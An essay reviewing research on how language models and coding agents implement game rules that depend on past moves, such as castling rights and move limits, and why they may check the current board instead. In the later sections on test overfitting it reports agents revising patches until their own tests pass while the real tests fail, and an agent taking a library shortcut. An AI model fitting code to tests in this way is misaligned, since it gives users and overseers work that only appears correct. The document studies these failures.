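Writing the same rules in several formats and comparing the results can reveal mistakes. Nguyen did this for Vietnamese Mathematical Chess, in which the pieces carry the numbers 0 to 9 and players use arithmetic to determine captures. The Python, GDL and OpenSpiel versions showed no differences across 210 states under nine settings, or in one possible next state for each of the 158 states in which play could continue. A separately written test of legal moves also matched the main Python rules on 600 positions containing 59,707 legal actions.

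Nguyen's game also has a history-dependent rule that ends it after 300 single moves. In one demonstration, the players repeat a four-move cycle that returns every piece to its starting place. The game continues after 4 moves but is a draw after 300, although the board and the player to move are the same. The two histories form an aliased pair, so all three versions store the number of moves played. The score depends on past captures, but a program can calculate it without memory from the pieces that are missing, because pieces never return to the board.

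A comparison like this finds an error only if the versions disagree on a tested state. If all three had omitted the move count, they could have agreed on the wrong result. The same could happen if one coding agent misread the castling rule and wrote every version from that misreading. Nguyen's tests show that the versions agree on the cases tried, but not that the specification matches the rules people play by. Nguyen notes that historical and tournament variants may differ.

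He and colleagues check game descriptions against stated properties and automatically search for a minimal repair when a property fails. In a tic-tac-toe test, they deleted the `next` rule that gives player x the turn after player o. At first they required only that players always have a legal move, that the game end within nine steps and that either player be able to win. The minimal repair gave x the turn at every step, which met all three requirements but let both players move at once.

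He and colleagues then ruled out repairs that give x the turn permanently. One of the minimal remaining repairs restored the original rule, but another gave x the next turn unless x had just marked one particular corner. When they also required strict turn-taking, every minimal repair produced a game equivalent to the original. One of these repairs gives x the turn after x makes the empty move. This condition differs from the deleted one but has the same effect, because x can make the empty move only when it is o's turn. Finding a first repair took between 35 and 122 seconds for this nine-cell game, and they name scaling as a possible limitation.

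A wrong castling rule would also pass the usual requirements, which are that players always have a move, the game always ends and either side can win. A chess description that meets these requirements would still meet them if it let a king castle after moving and returning. Castling is never the only legal move, because the king could instead step onto the square it would cross. To detect the error, the description's author would have to add a property such as "once the king has left e1, White may never castle". The property language used by He and colleagues has "next" but no operators for the past, so the author would have to write this as a condition on a fixed number of later steps. The author would also have to understand the castling rule correctly to write the property.

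A simpler check, proof by induction, could catch the missing renewal rule. Such a proof shows that a property holds at the start and that every legal move preserves it. Thielscher suggests using these proofs to show, for example, that marks in tic-tac-toe are permanent. An author could likewise try to prove that `kingMoved` stays true after any legal move, and the proof would fail if the second line were missing. But this check can't help if the author never created a `kingMoved` fact.

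### Does a formal language prevent the error?

GDL allows an author to write a rule that ignores relevant history. A castling rule that checks only the home squares is valid GDL, and so is one whose `kingMoved` fact disappears after a move. Legality rules in GDL cannot consult past moves directly, but the author still has to recognize which past events matter.

Past-time logic removes more of the risk, because a generated monitor updates the stored bits correctly. Its operators are also close to the wording of many rules, so "has already moved" becomes "once". But whoever writes the formula can still put "the king is on e1" instead of "not once the king moves", and the monitor will enforce that wrong condition as written. The substitution error can now happen when someone translates the rule from ordinary language into the formula. Studies of model-written rules address how reliably language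 models make that translation.

A formal description makes some errors easier to find. In GDL, everything a program remembers appears as a fact in the state. If the facts describe only the pieces and the player to move, a reader can tell without running a game that the castling rule must be wrong. In ordinary code, what the program remembers could be in any variable, so the reader may have to search the whole program.

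A language model that reads the rules may also misapply them. Świechowski and colleagues asked four models to work out the states that follow from given moves in 35 GDL games. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was fully correct in 95.6% of cases after one move and 73.4% after five. In some checkers variants, the two strongest models often kept facts that no rule renewed. In another game, they applied sensible rules that were missing from the description. Replacing meaningful names with placeholders reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy after five moves to 58.3%, which suggests that it relied partly on the names.

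The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and the study did not test them on finding errors. But a model reviewing the faulty castling description could easily make the same mistake and treat a fact called `kingMoved` as if it stays true. A GDL simulator would apply the rules exactly as written, but it would expose the error only in a game where the king moves, returns to its starting square and could otherwise castle.

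## What have studies of model-written games found?

Games are convenient for finding substitution errors because a researcher can run a model's program and compare its behaviour with the written rules. Several studies have collected such programs, but none compares rules about the past with equally hard rules about the present, so their overall error rates can't show whether dependence on history causes the errors. Some individual errors and successes are more informative.

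### Games that end after the first move

*Boardwalk* reports the error that looks most like a substitution. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o the written rules of 12 board games and asked them to write Python programs. They disguised the games, so that tic-tac-toe became "Peridot" with pieces called A and V. Each model wrote every game first without a required framework, then within one the researchers supplied, and finally by adapting its first version to that framework. The researchers tested the resulting 108 programs by playing them and found no errors in 38.9%, while 24.1% were unplayable.

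Nine Men's Morris, Kharebga and Unashogi all begin with players placing pieces on the board, and capturing becomes the goal only in a later phase. Many of the programs that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote for these games ended play after the first move because they counted the opponent's pieces and found none.

In Nine Men's Morris, whether a player has lost can depend on earlier moves as well as the pieces on the board. Under the usual rules, each player has nine pieces, and the players take turns placing them. A player who completes a row of three removes an enemy piece. After placing all their pieces, the players slide them along the lines, and a player who is down to two pieces loses. Suppose White has four pieces on the board, three of them in a row, while Black has two and is to play. This can happen after seven placements, when Black still has six pieces to place. It can also happen near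 the end, when White has just completed the row and reduced Black from three pieces to two. Black has lost only in the second case. People at a real board can see the unplaced pieces beside it, but a program has to store their number or the phase of the game.

The faulty programs fit the definition of a substitution error well. The rule depends on whether a player has lost their pieces, but the code checks only whether the player has any. This check ends games too early but never misses a player who has really lost everything. The models also had access to the information they needed. Boardwalk's framework counts the turns played, which is enough to tell when placement ends in Nine Men's Morris, and the models could store any information in their free versions.

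Boardwalk describes the fault differently, as a failure to account for the first move. That suggests a start-of-game bug, in which the model wrote the check for the middle of a game and did not handle the empty board. The model may also have left out the condition that the check applies only after placement.

Playing the games can't always separate these explanations. If captures begin only after placement, a player has no pieces on the board only before their first placement or after losing them all. Skipping the check on the first move would then fix the program completely, whatever caused the error. Nine Men's Morris helps more in telling the explanations apart, because a program that ends the game whenever a player has fewer than three pieces would fail again on the second move even if it skipped the check on the first. The researchers have published all the programs, so someone could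 look for this difference in the code.

Boardwalk's other common errors suggest that rules depending only on the current state were at least as hard. All three models ignored forced captures in checkers in most of their versions. In Kharebga, they wrongly captured several pieces at once when these stood between the same two enemy pieces, and in Unashogi they let one piece move diagonally backwards. A program can apply each of these rules using only the current board. Every version of Nine Men's Morris had errors, but Boardwalk attributes this mainly to the shape of the board, because the models often failed to recognize that two points were adjacent.

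The framework may have made errors in how the game ended more common. Across the three models, 14 programs written directly for the framework had such errors, compared with 7 of the free versions. The framework requires a function that receives the game state and returns whether the game is over, which could encourage a model to look only at the board. However, errors in checking moves also rose from 7 to 14, so the framework seems to have made programming harder in general.

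The researchers chose Python over Ludii, which has built-in terms for phases and repetition, because models know Python much better. They note that when an earlier system wrote game descriptions in Ludii, only 72% compiled. But a model working in Python has to keep track of the phase on its own.

Today's coding agents are unlikely to make the same error. Newer models surpassed these three long ago, and these three also wrote each program without running it. A coding agent that played one game would immediately notice that it ended after a single move, but it could much more easily miss illegal castling.

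### Correct programs when researchers supply the state

The strongest results in the models' favour come from Google DeepMind. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write programs for ten games, four of which they had invented. For each game, the model received the written rules and records of five matches between players who moved at random. The researchers automatically created tests for each move in these records. A test gave the program the state before the move and checked whether it returned the right next state, legal moves and rewards. When a test failed, the model saw the error message and revised the program, with up to 500 attempts allowed. The researchers then measured accuracy on 10,000 steps from one state to the next, taken from other matches.

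For the five games with no hidden information, the programs passed all the tests used in writing them. On the new transitions, they were right 100% of the time in four games and 99.93% of the time in backgammon.

However, most of these games have no rules that depend on past moves. A program can apply all the rules of tic-tac-toe, its enlarged version and Connect Four using only the board and whose turn it is. The same is true of the invented "generalized chess", at least in the written form that the model received. This game uses a 5×5 board and three kinds of piece, and has no castling, en passant or repetition rule. Its infantry can advance two squares on any move, not just their first.

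Some generalized chess matches ended in draws that the written rules can't explain. Under the written rules, a player wins by capturing the enemy general, and no other outcome is given. In matches between a player using the model's program and one using the game's real code, 39% were draws when the model's side went first and 34% when it went second. The game or the test arena may limit the number of moves. Such a limit would depend on history, but it isn't in the rules given to the model, so handling it correctly wouldn't show that the model can code a written rule about the past.

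Other games in the study do have history-dependent rules. The table lists the clearest examples and the accuracy of the study's main method on new transitions in each.

| Game | Rule about the past | Was the missing fact in the supplied state? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | A double gives the player a second turn | Unclear | 99.93% |
| Quadranto | The game is a draw after 20 moves | Almost certainly | 100% |
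| Bargaining | A player can agree only after an offer | Yes, as a list of offers | 98.3% |
| Gin rummy | If both players pass on the first card, the next draw must be from the stock | At least partly, as the game's phase | 74.6% |

In backgammon, a player who rolls a double makes four moves instead of two. The study's version splits these into two turns of two moves each. Two games can therefore have the same board position, dice and player to move, while in one the player has just rolled and will get another turn, and in the other the player is already on the second turn. About 7 in 10,000 test transitions went wrong in backgammon, but Lehrach and colleagues don't identify them. Doubles are only one possible source of the errors, because the game also has complicated rules about re-entering captured pieces and removing pieces from the board.

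Quadranto is the most useful case because its written rules state a move limit. Two players chase each other on a 4×4 grid, and the game is a draw if neither has caught the other after 20 moves in total. If the supplied state contained only the players' squares and whose turn it was, the same state could occur after 17 moves and after 19. If the next move caught nobody, the game would continue in the first case and end in the second, so no program could predict both outcomes correctly from that state. Draws were common in the study's matches, so a program limited to that state would almost certainly have made errors on a large test set. Perfect accuracy therefore implies that the supplied state included a move count or something equivalent.

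The study includes two of the model's programs for Bargaining, a game in which two players make offers about how to divide a set of items. Both programs add each offer to a list called `offer_history` and increase a counter called `num_turns`, but neither creates these fields, so they must already have been in the starting state that the researchers supplied. Both programs also end the game after ten offers with no reward for either player. The written rules are a general essay about haggling and contain no such limit, so the model must have inferred it from the example games. Gemini could evidently make good use of a record of past offers when it was given one.

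Gin rummy was the clear failure. Even after 500 attempts, the programs were right on only 74.6% of new transitions with one method for handling hidden cards and 82.4% with the other. This is weak evidence of trouble with history-dependent rules, because the rules tell players to check the current phase before choosing a move, so the programs didn't have to reconstruct it from earlier play. Lehrach and colleagues instead suspect the scoring, which has many steps. After a player ends the round, both players sort their cards into groups, the opponent may add cards to that player's groups, and then they compare points.

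In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what the state should contain. If the same test were run on ordinary chess with a `kingMoved` field in the state, the model would see the field change in the example games, and a program that didn't update it would fail a test. The model would not have to infer that the program needs to record whether the king has moved. Lehrach and colleagues therefore show that a model can correctly use and update memory that someone else has designed, which is easier than turning a written rule into a program from scratch.

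### When the model has to design the state

*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* leaves the contents of the game state to the model that writes the program. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, on 23 games and tested it on seven others. They compared it with GPT-4o, giving each model one attempt at each program. To test whether the programs followed the rules, they had a larger model write about five short scenarios per game. Each scenario plays a list of moves and then checks facts such as whose turn it is, whether the game is over and who has won. Programs from the best version of the small model passed 14.4% of these checks on average, and GPT-4o's passed 33.8%.

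This study also includes Quadranto, and GPT-4o passed only 33.6% of the game's scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was perfect, and GPT-4o may have scored lower partly because it had to design the state. But Gemini was also a stronger model, saw example states, and could correct its mistakes. The two studies also measured accuracy differently.

The researchers inspected some of the small model's Quadranto programs and found that they didn't mark the game as over when it had ended. The published description doesn't show whether these programs never counted the 20 moves, or counted them correctly but mishandled endings in general, including when one player catches the other.

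GPT-4o's scores across games give no sign that history was the main difficulty. It scored 33.6% on generalized chess, the same as on Quadranto, although the written rules of generalized chess involve no history. It scored lower, 19.2%, on Y, a game in which players try to connect three sides of the board with their stones and a program can tell who has won from the stones alone. Some of the study's scenarios are directly relevant because they test draws at a maximum number of turns, but the results are averages over all the scenarios for a game.

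A missing memory variable can be hard to interpret, as in a Gin rummy program written by the small model. The program's state has no field for the current phase, and the turn passes to the opponent as soon as a player draws from the stock, without a discard. A program that stored the players' hands could tell that a discard was due without a phase field, because a player who has drawn holds one card more than usual. This program's starting state contains no hands at all, which is a much more basic problem than a tendency to ignore history.

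For games with hidden information, the researchers asked for a function that takes what one player has seen and produces a complete sequence of earlier moves that could explain it. The small model sometimes wrote a function that returned only the last action, with a comment that the full logic was too difficult. The comment makes clear that the simplification was deliberate, and comments like this would help a researcher distinguish such simplifications from misreadings of the rule.

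The study's reference programs are some evidence that newer models can implement history-dependent rules. Gemini 3 Pro wrote candidate programs for all 30 games, including chess and Go, which can't be implemented correctly using the current board alone. The researchers had the model revise its programs until they passed a set of tests, adapted from OpenSpiel for the established games. But the study doesn't report which rules the first drafts got wrong, and a model could know chess and Go well without reading the supplied rules.

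### Chess programs by coding agents

The studies so far mostly tested models that wrote a program in one attempt or revised it within a fixed procedure. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) studied full coding agents. Between February and April 2026, they used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to build 34 chess programs in 17 languages, from Python to Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with eight commands. The agents ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken. The person giving instructions asked for a chess program and reported failures, but didn't explain the rules or suggest how to write the code.

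Agents wrote at least one working program in every language. In the main collection of 29 programs, an automatic text search found signs of castling in 28 and of en passant in 26. This shows that agents usually included the two rules without a reminder, but not that the rules were correct. The search looked for typical words in the code and documentation, so it could miss a rule in an unusual language, and it couldn't distinguish programs that stored castling rights from programs that checked the home squares.

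The agents also wrote correctness tests without being asked to. A standard test compares the program's count of possible move sequences with published counts, and Acher and Jézéquel regard a match as strong evidence that the program generates moves correctly. One early program imported the chess rules from an existing library, python-chess, instead of implementing them. The researchers checked for such shortcuts and redirected the agent when they found one.

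Even without a library, an agent writing a chess program can use FEN, a standard format for recording positions. The search found signs of FEN in all 29 programs. FEN's castling field records whether earlier moves have ruled out castling, so the agent's code only has to keep that field up to date.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, describes an agent's work on a task called regex-chess. The program receives a position in FEN and has to produce the positions that legal moves can lead to, with updated castling rights. In one run, an early version left White's castling rights intact after the king moved to e2. The agent fixed this and then found three more bugs. The program confused the rights belonging to Black's two rooks, kept a castling right after a promoting pawn captured on a rook's square, and listed some castling moves twice.

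This program eventually failed on a rule about the current position. It allowed the king to castle out of check, because its test for attacks missed enemy pieces attacking along a file or diagonal. In one position it found seven moves where python-chess found six. The plan for the castling code had required only an empty path between king and rook and an intact castling right, so it covered the history-dependent condition but omitted the requirement that the king not be in check. A version of the model with more training later wrote a program that passed all the task's tests and did not allow castling out of check.

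If agents neglected history in particular, one would expect the opposite result. But this is a single run on a famous game, and the input format already had a field for castling rights. The early bugs show that an agent can have the right memory variable and still fail to update it in some of the cases that matter.

A benchmark for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, shows how such a bug can look like a missing rule. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a player loses if a position occurs for the third time and that player has given check on every move since the first occurrence. Any other threefold repetition is a draw. To apply this rule, a program must remember which moves gave check. The benchmark's software had a suitable variable for this and recorded its value after each move, but a fault made all 57,000 records read "No". It therefore scored every threefold repetition as a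 draw, including 43 in which one side had been giving check continuously. Someone who saw only these results could easily conclude that the programmer had forgotten the rule or replaced it with a plain repetition check. It is unclear whether a person or a model wrote the faulty code.

### Remembering a game and reading its rules

An agent that writes correct castling code may have followed the written rule, or it may already know chess. Acher and Jézéquel gave their agents no rules, so their results measure what the agents already knew. Boardwalk tried to test whether models could work from written rules by disguising the games, but a model could still recognize chess from its rules. The six well-known games in Boardwalk accounted for 38.4% of all errors and more than half of the perfect programs. This may reflect the models' familiarity with those games, but the study didn't check whether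 the six obscure games were harder to program.

Prior knowledge can also make a model depart from the rules it is given. Świechowski and colleagues found this when they asked models to work out game states from formal rules. The formal description of one game, *farmers*, lacked the expected rule that a player who buys or grows one kind of goods loses any other kind they hold. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when asked whether the description contained mistakes, but it applied the missing rule when it had to work out the next state.

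This resembles a substitution error, because the model replaced the given rule with a more familiar one. But the models didn't consistently ignore the past. In *farmers*, they removed goods that players should have kept according to the description, while in the checkers variants mentioned earlier, they kept facts from earlier in the game that should have disappeared.

Misleading names in a game description reduced accuracy more than placeholders did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy after five moves was 64.3% when random strings replaced the original names and 52.3% when unrelated dictionary words replaced them. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that the everyday meanings of these words conflicted with the rules. Misleading names in code could have a similar effect on a coding agent, although the study didn't test code.

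Simulating a game and programming it are different tasks. Lehrach and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro play generalized chess directly, without a program to list the legal moves. It forfeited 189 of 200 games by attempting an illegal move or causing an error. Yet the programs it wrote from the same rules made no mistakes on the test transitions. A model that applies rules unreliably while playing can still write them correctly as code, especially when it can use tests to fix its mistakes. The errors in Świechowski and colleagues' study are therefore weak evidence of how often a coding agent would make similar mistakes.

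If models do rely on memory when they write code, familiar games could lead them to make the opposite error, which is to check history when the rules don't require it. Suppose a chess variant let a king castle from its home square even if it had moved and returned. An agent that remembered ordinary chess might add a "has moved" flag and wrongly forbid the move. Memory of ordinary chess could then explain both correct castling in ordinary chess and wrong castling in this variant.

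Results from unfamiliar games are therefore better evidence, as long as the rules state the condition about the past and the model has to decide what to store. Boardwalk's Kharebga and Unashogi programs nearly meet these conditions, as do the Quadranto programs in which the model designed its own state. Both sets contain errors that could come from replacing a history-dependent rule with a check on the current state. But the programs were written by small or outdated models that couldn't run and revise their code, and neither study examined them closely enough to rule out the simpler explanations.

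## Why might a model check the present instead of the past?

If closer study showed that the faulty Kharebga or Quadranto programs checked the position instead of the history, the next step would be to find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause. A developer can easily change a function that receives too little information, but not a habit that a model picked up in training. The table lists six possible explanations, each with a prediction that would help distinguish it from the others.

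| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Learned association: the model has often met the condition and the proxy together | Errors are common where the link is familiar, as between "never moved" and "on its starting square", even in an invented game. They are rare where an equally accurate proxy has no familiar link to the condition |
| Interface: a function such as `legal_actions(state)` invites code that reads only the board | Errors fall in familiar and unfamiliar games alike when the function also receives the list of moves |
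| Recall: the model reproduces code for a game it knows | Errors follow the known game's rules, so changing a rule causes mistakes in either direction. They fall when the model can't recognize the game |
| Loose wording: the text doesn't make clear which past event counts | Careful human readers also disagree about the rule, and errors fall when the text names the event exactly |
| Economy: the model prefers shorter code | Errors rise with the amount of code a rule needs, whether the rule concerns the past or the present |
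| Weak tracking: the model loses its place in long sequences | Errors rise when the agent has to work from long game records, and fall when the records are short |

Several of these causes could act together. For example, a function called `legal_actions(state)` might both hide the history and lead the model to draw on chess programs in its training data. The evidence on these explanations comes from related tasks.

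### Learned associations

Such a learned association would be an example of *shortcut learning*. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term for decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In their simplest example, they trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned to classify them by location instead of shape.

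Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fail on the training examples. Others fit those examples but fail on new ones from the same source, which is overfitting. A shortcut passes both tests and fails only on examples that differ systematically from the training data, while the intended rule passes all three. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all separate the stars from the moons in the original pictures, so testing a network on more pictures from the same source can't show which of the three it uses.

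The same is true of a castling rule that only checks whether the king and rook are on their home squares. Testing it on more games will never expose the error if no moved king or rook stands on a home square in any of them. An aliased pair, meaning two games that reach the same board but differ in whether castling is still allowed, will expose it, just as a moon in the wrong corner exposes the network.

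Language models also find rules that fit their examples but miss the intended idea. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 puzzles, each showing a few grids of coloured cells before and after some change. The models had to state the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Given the grids as text, OpenAI's o3 produced the right output for 77% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people who saw them as images. But the models' stated rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did.

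In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples, even though the numbers were arbitrary, but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. Although newer models have overtaken the ones in this study, the puzzle shows that a capable model can mistake an accidental pattern for the rule and describe it precisely.

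Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, found a similar effect in code. They changed the names of functions and variables without changing what the programs did, then asked models which of two descriptions matched each program. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99% of the time with either the original names or neutral placeholders. Its accuracy fell to 76% when the names came from the program that matched the wrong description. The usual meaning of the names therefore sometimes misled the model, even though the code contradicted it.

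In a further experiment, Shen and colleagues found a limit to this effect. They asked models for the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, when the nearby code determined the answer. A misleading or neutral name then changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points, and sometimes improved it. These were older models, and they were reading code instead of writing it. Still, the contrast suggests that a familiar association has less influence when the deciding evidence is nearby, as it is when a rule plainly requires that the king has not moved.

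To show that a wrong answer comes from a shortcut and not from general confusion, researchers can plant the shortcut themselves. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), researchers trained models on problems in which an irrelevant signal always agreed with the right answer. One such signal was whether the answer came at an odd or even position in the model's written working. When the researchers broke the link, models with access to the signal often followed it, while a different kind of model without access stayed much more accurate.

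### What changes when the model has the rule

The network that sorted stars from moons learned only from pictures. Geirhos and colleagues point out that it could not have worked out from the pictures that the researchers meant it to use shape. A coding agent that reads the Laws of Chess, however, learns that a king that has moved may not castle. If the agent writes a home-square check anyway, it has failed to apply information it had.

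The agent's model may still have learned an association from the text and code it was trained on, but the written rule counters that association every time the agent reads it. Findings about classifiers therefore make the substitution error plausible but don't show how common it is.

An agent resembles a classifier much more closely once it revises its code to pass tests. Suppose it correctly adds a `king_moved` flag but sets it at the wrong moment, so the program forbids a legal castling move in one recorded game. The agent could repair the flag, or delete it and check the home squares instead. Both changes pass if no king in the recorded games returns to its home square. The recorded games now serve the same purpose as the classifier's training pictures, and the agent can finish the task without rereading the written rule.

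*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when models revise code that fails a test. Each model read a bug report from a Python project and wrote both a patch and a test. If the patch failed the test, the model could revise either of them, up to 15 times. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, revision turned 22 failing patches into passing ones, but 14 of the 22 (64%) then failed the project's own tests, which the model had not seen. Of the 229 patches that passed at the first attempt, 50 (22%) failed the project's tests.

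Part of this difference must come from the bugs, since the revised patches were for cases where the model had already failed once. But one example shows how the process can narrow what a program handles. The reported bug was that a web page displayed stored data in Python's format instead of JSON, a common format for exchanging data. The revised patch converted the data to JSON and passed a test containing one simple value. For data that JSON can't represent, it displayed an empty-value marker, although the project's own test required ordinary text.

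An agent can fit its code to a test it has never read. When Ahmed and colleagues hid the test from Claude and told it only whether its patch had passed, 8 of 14 successful revisions still failed the project's tests.

Agents that choose their own steps may be more likely than systems with a fixed workflow to check the present instead of the past. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) reports that 17–26% of one such agent's patches passed its own test but failed the real tests, compared with 4–5% for a fixed-workflow system. Both used models from 2024. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) describes the same weakness in benchmark results, where patches often pass tests that are too weak to verify them.

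None of these studies singled out rules about the past, but they suggest that the shortcut may appear during revision rather than in an agent's first draft.

### Interface, economy and wording

A program's design can also depend on parts of the prompt unrelated to the rule. Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Invisible Lottery*, gave models the same programming tasks with different incidental details and recorded which method each program used. Details that should be irrelevant, such as a team name or a colour theme, shifted the choice of method by 26 percentage points on average. Mentioning a particular Python library raised the use of one method from 17% to 83%.

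If a library name can do this, a function signature that takes only the current state could plausibly discourage a model from storing history. Narula and colleagues did not test this, because they kept the signatures fixed. The nearest comparison is Boardwalk's required framework, but it seems to have made programming harder in general, so it is poor evidence of a specific effect on how models handle history.

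One of Narula and colleagues' tasks involved a history-dependent rule, a *rate limiter* that accepts a request only if fewer than a set number arrived during a recent period. With no added instruction about priorities, 90% of the programs kept a sliding window of recent requests. When the prompt stressed that memory was scarce, only 3.6% did, and 71% kept counts for blocks of time.

These programs still rely on the past, because a count is a record of earlier events. But it is a coarser record, so it can lead to a different decision. Suppose the limit is two requests in any 60 seconds and a program restarts its count every minute. It will accept requests at 50, 55 and 65 seconds, even though all three fall within 15 seconds. If it counted in much shorter blocks, the error could be negligible.

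This result only weakly supports the idea that models check the present to write less code. Models saved memory when instructed to, but nearly all chose the fuller record otherwise. Saving memory is also different from writing less code. A better test would compare a history-dependent rule with a rule about the present that takes equally long to program, and see whether models shorten both equally often.

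Narula and colleagues also tried naming the desired method, and the models used it in 118 of 120 programs. An instruction to store whether the king has moved would therefore probably work whatever had caused the error, so its success would reveal little about the cause.

The effects of loose wording and recall are hard to separate, because clearer text often contains more of the words that identify a familiar problem. A vague rule can sometimes lead to better code than a precise one. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) describes 69 programming tasks on which several models did consistently better after the researchers made the prompts less complete or less precise. The researchers attribute the gains to the loss of misleading words that had led the models to retrieve the wrong solution.

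An experiment could separate the two explanations for castling by changing the clarity of the rule and the familiarity of the game independently. Writing "the king has made at least one move earlier in this game" would make the condition more explicit while keeping the game recognizable as chess. Renaming the king and rook would make chess harder to recognize without removing any ambiguity in the rule. If only the explicit wording reduces errors, the original wording is the more likely cause, whereas recall is more likely if only the renaming reduces them.

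### When the past is the misleading cue

Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert, shows that information about the past can mislead a program as easily as information about the present. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to drive from camera images. If the images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, the program can learn to brake when the light is on. This works on recordings of a human driver but fails on the road, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked.

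An expert's previous action can mislead a program in the same way. People who are braking now were usually braking a moment ago, so copying the last action predicts the next one well. De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the program's input in several simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, the program with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it hadn't trained on, but scored worse when it played.

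De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier driving study that compared two programs, identical except that only one received information about where the car had been.

| | With the car's past positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

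The collision counts varied widely between runs, but the program without the history did better on every measure of actual driving. A history of the car's movements contains useful information, but it also reveals the driver's recent actions. Those actions came from an expert in the recordings, but they come from the program itself when it drives, so any mistake it makes becomes part of the evidence for its next decision.

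*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the *copycat problem*. In the related *inertia problem*, the misleading cue is in the present. A program that can see the car's speed learns that a stationary car should stay stationary. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), such errors remain a hazard of imitation learning. Each type has needed its own fix, and the general remedy of repeatedly asking the expert what to do takes a lot of the expert's time.

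These cases suggest that models have no general tendency to use the present instead of the past. They use whatever predicts the answer well in their examples, which can be a current speed or a past action. A coding agent could likewise choose a proxy from the history. Given the full list of moves, it might check only whether the king moved on the player's last turn, which would get the castling rule wrong even though the program reads the history.

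*Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?* (Chen and Glasserman, 2026) found that language models used history they should have ignored in a simulated financial market. The paper simulates a *limit order book*, which lists the offers to buy and sell waiting at each price. The chances of the next event depended only on the offers currently in the book. The models were trained from scratch on sequences of events, and between 95.5% and 99.4% of the sequences they generated were valid.

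Chen and Glasserman next compared pairs of different histories that led to the same order book. Unlike in aliased pairs, the histories here should make no difference. For each pair, they generated continuations after one history and checked whether the model also treated them as possible after the other. All the continuations passed in only 42–61% of the pairs, depending on the model. A simple table of how often each event followed each state scored 99.9%, so the training data did not cause the failures.

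In one pair of histories, a model gave a certain buy order a probability of 28% after the first and 0.2% after the second. After many buy orders, a model tended to predict fewer in future, although the simulation contained no such pattern. Near-perfect sequences had hidden this dependence on the past. The coding equivalent would be a program that rejects a legal move because of an irrelevant earlier event.

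### Keeping track of long sequences

In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed language models long records of rock-paper-scissors games and asked which strategy from a list each player was using. Some players ignored past rounds and either always made the same choice or picked at random with fixed probabilities. Others followed a rule based on recent rounds, such as copying the opponent's last move.

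Wang and colleagues call players who react to recent rounds "Markov" and those who ignore them "non-Markov". The term "non-Markovian reward" uses the word in the opposite sense, to mean a reward that depends on the past.

All seven model configurations were worse at identifying the players who used history, and the difference was statistically significant for all except GPT-5. Accuracy usually fell as the record grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds, although a standard statistical method identified every player at every length. In 42% of mistakes, the strategy the model named had almost the same overall proportions of rock, paper and scissors as the right one, so a test that compared only these proportions would have missed many mistakes.

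Wang and colleagues also asked four of the configurations to predict a single next move from a correct record. DeepSeek's reasoning model was right 93% of the time and GPT-5 83%, but GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek's chat model were right only slightly more than half the time. The two stronger models could usually apply a simple rule about the last round, so some of their mistakes in longer continuations came from failing to keep applying it.

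In a follow-up, the models continued sequences made up of three different letters, where the probabilities for the next letter depended on the previous one, two, four or eight letters. Most models did much worse when the probabilities depended on eight. Giving them the rule and its probabilities did not consistently fix this, so part of the difficulty was applying the rule rather than discovering it.

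Chess allows a more direct test of whether a model has learned how a state changes. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained small sequence models on about 10 million games between people. After every move, a model had to output the whole state: the piece on each square, whose turn it was, the castling rights, any possible en passant capture and the two move counters. They counted an answer as correct only if every part was right.

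They then tested the models on three sets of 10,000 games. The first came from human play. In the second, a program chose each move at random from the legal ones. Random games averaged about 330 single moves and human games about 70, so the third set contained random games cut to the same lengths as the human ones. The table gives the range across the four types of model at the largest size.

| Test games | States reported exactly |
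|---|---|
| Human play | 99.95–99.99% |
| Random play, cut to human lengths | 96.60–99.03% |
| Random play, full length | 61.19–81.13% |

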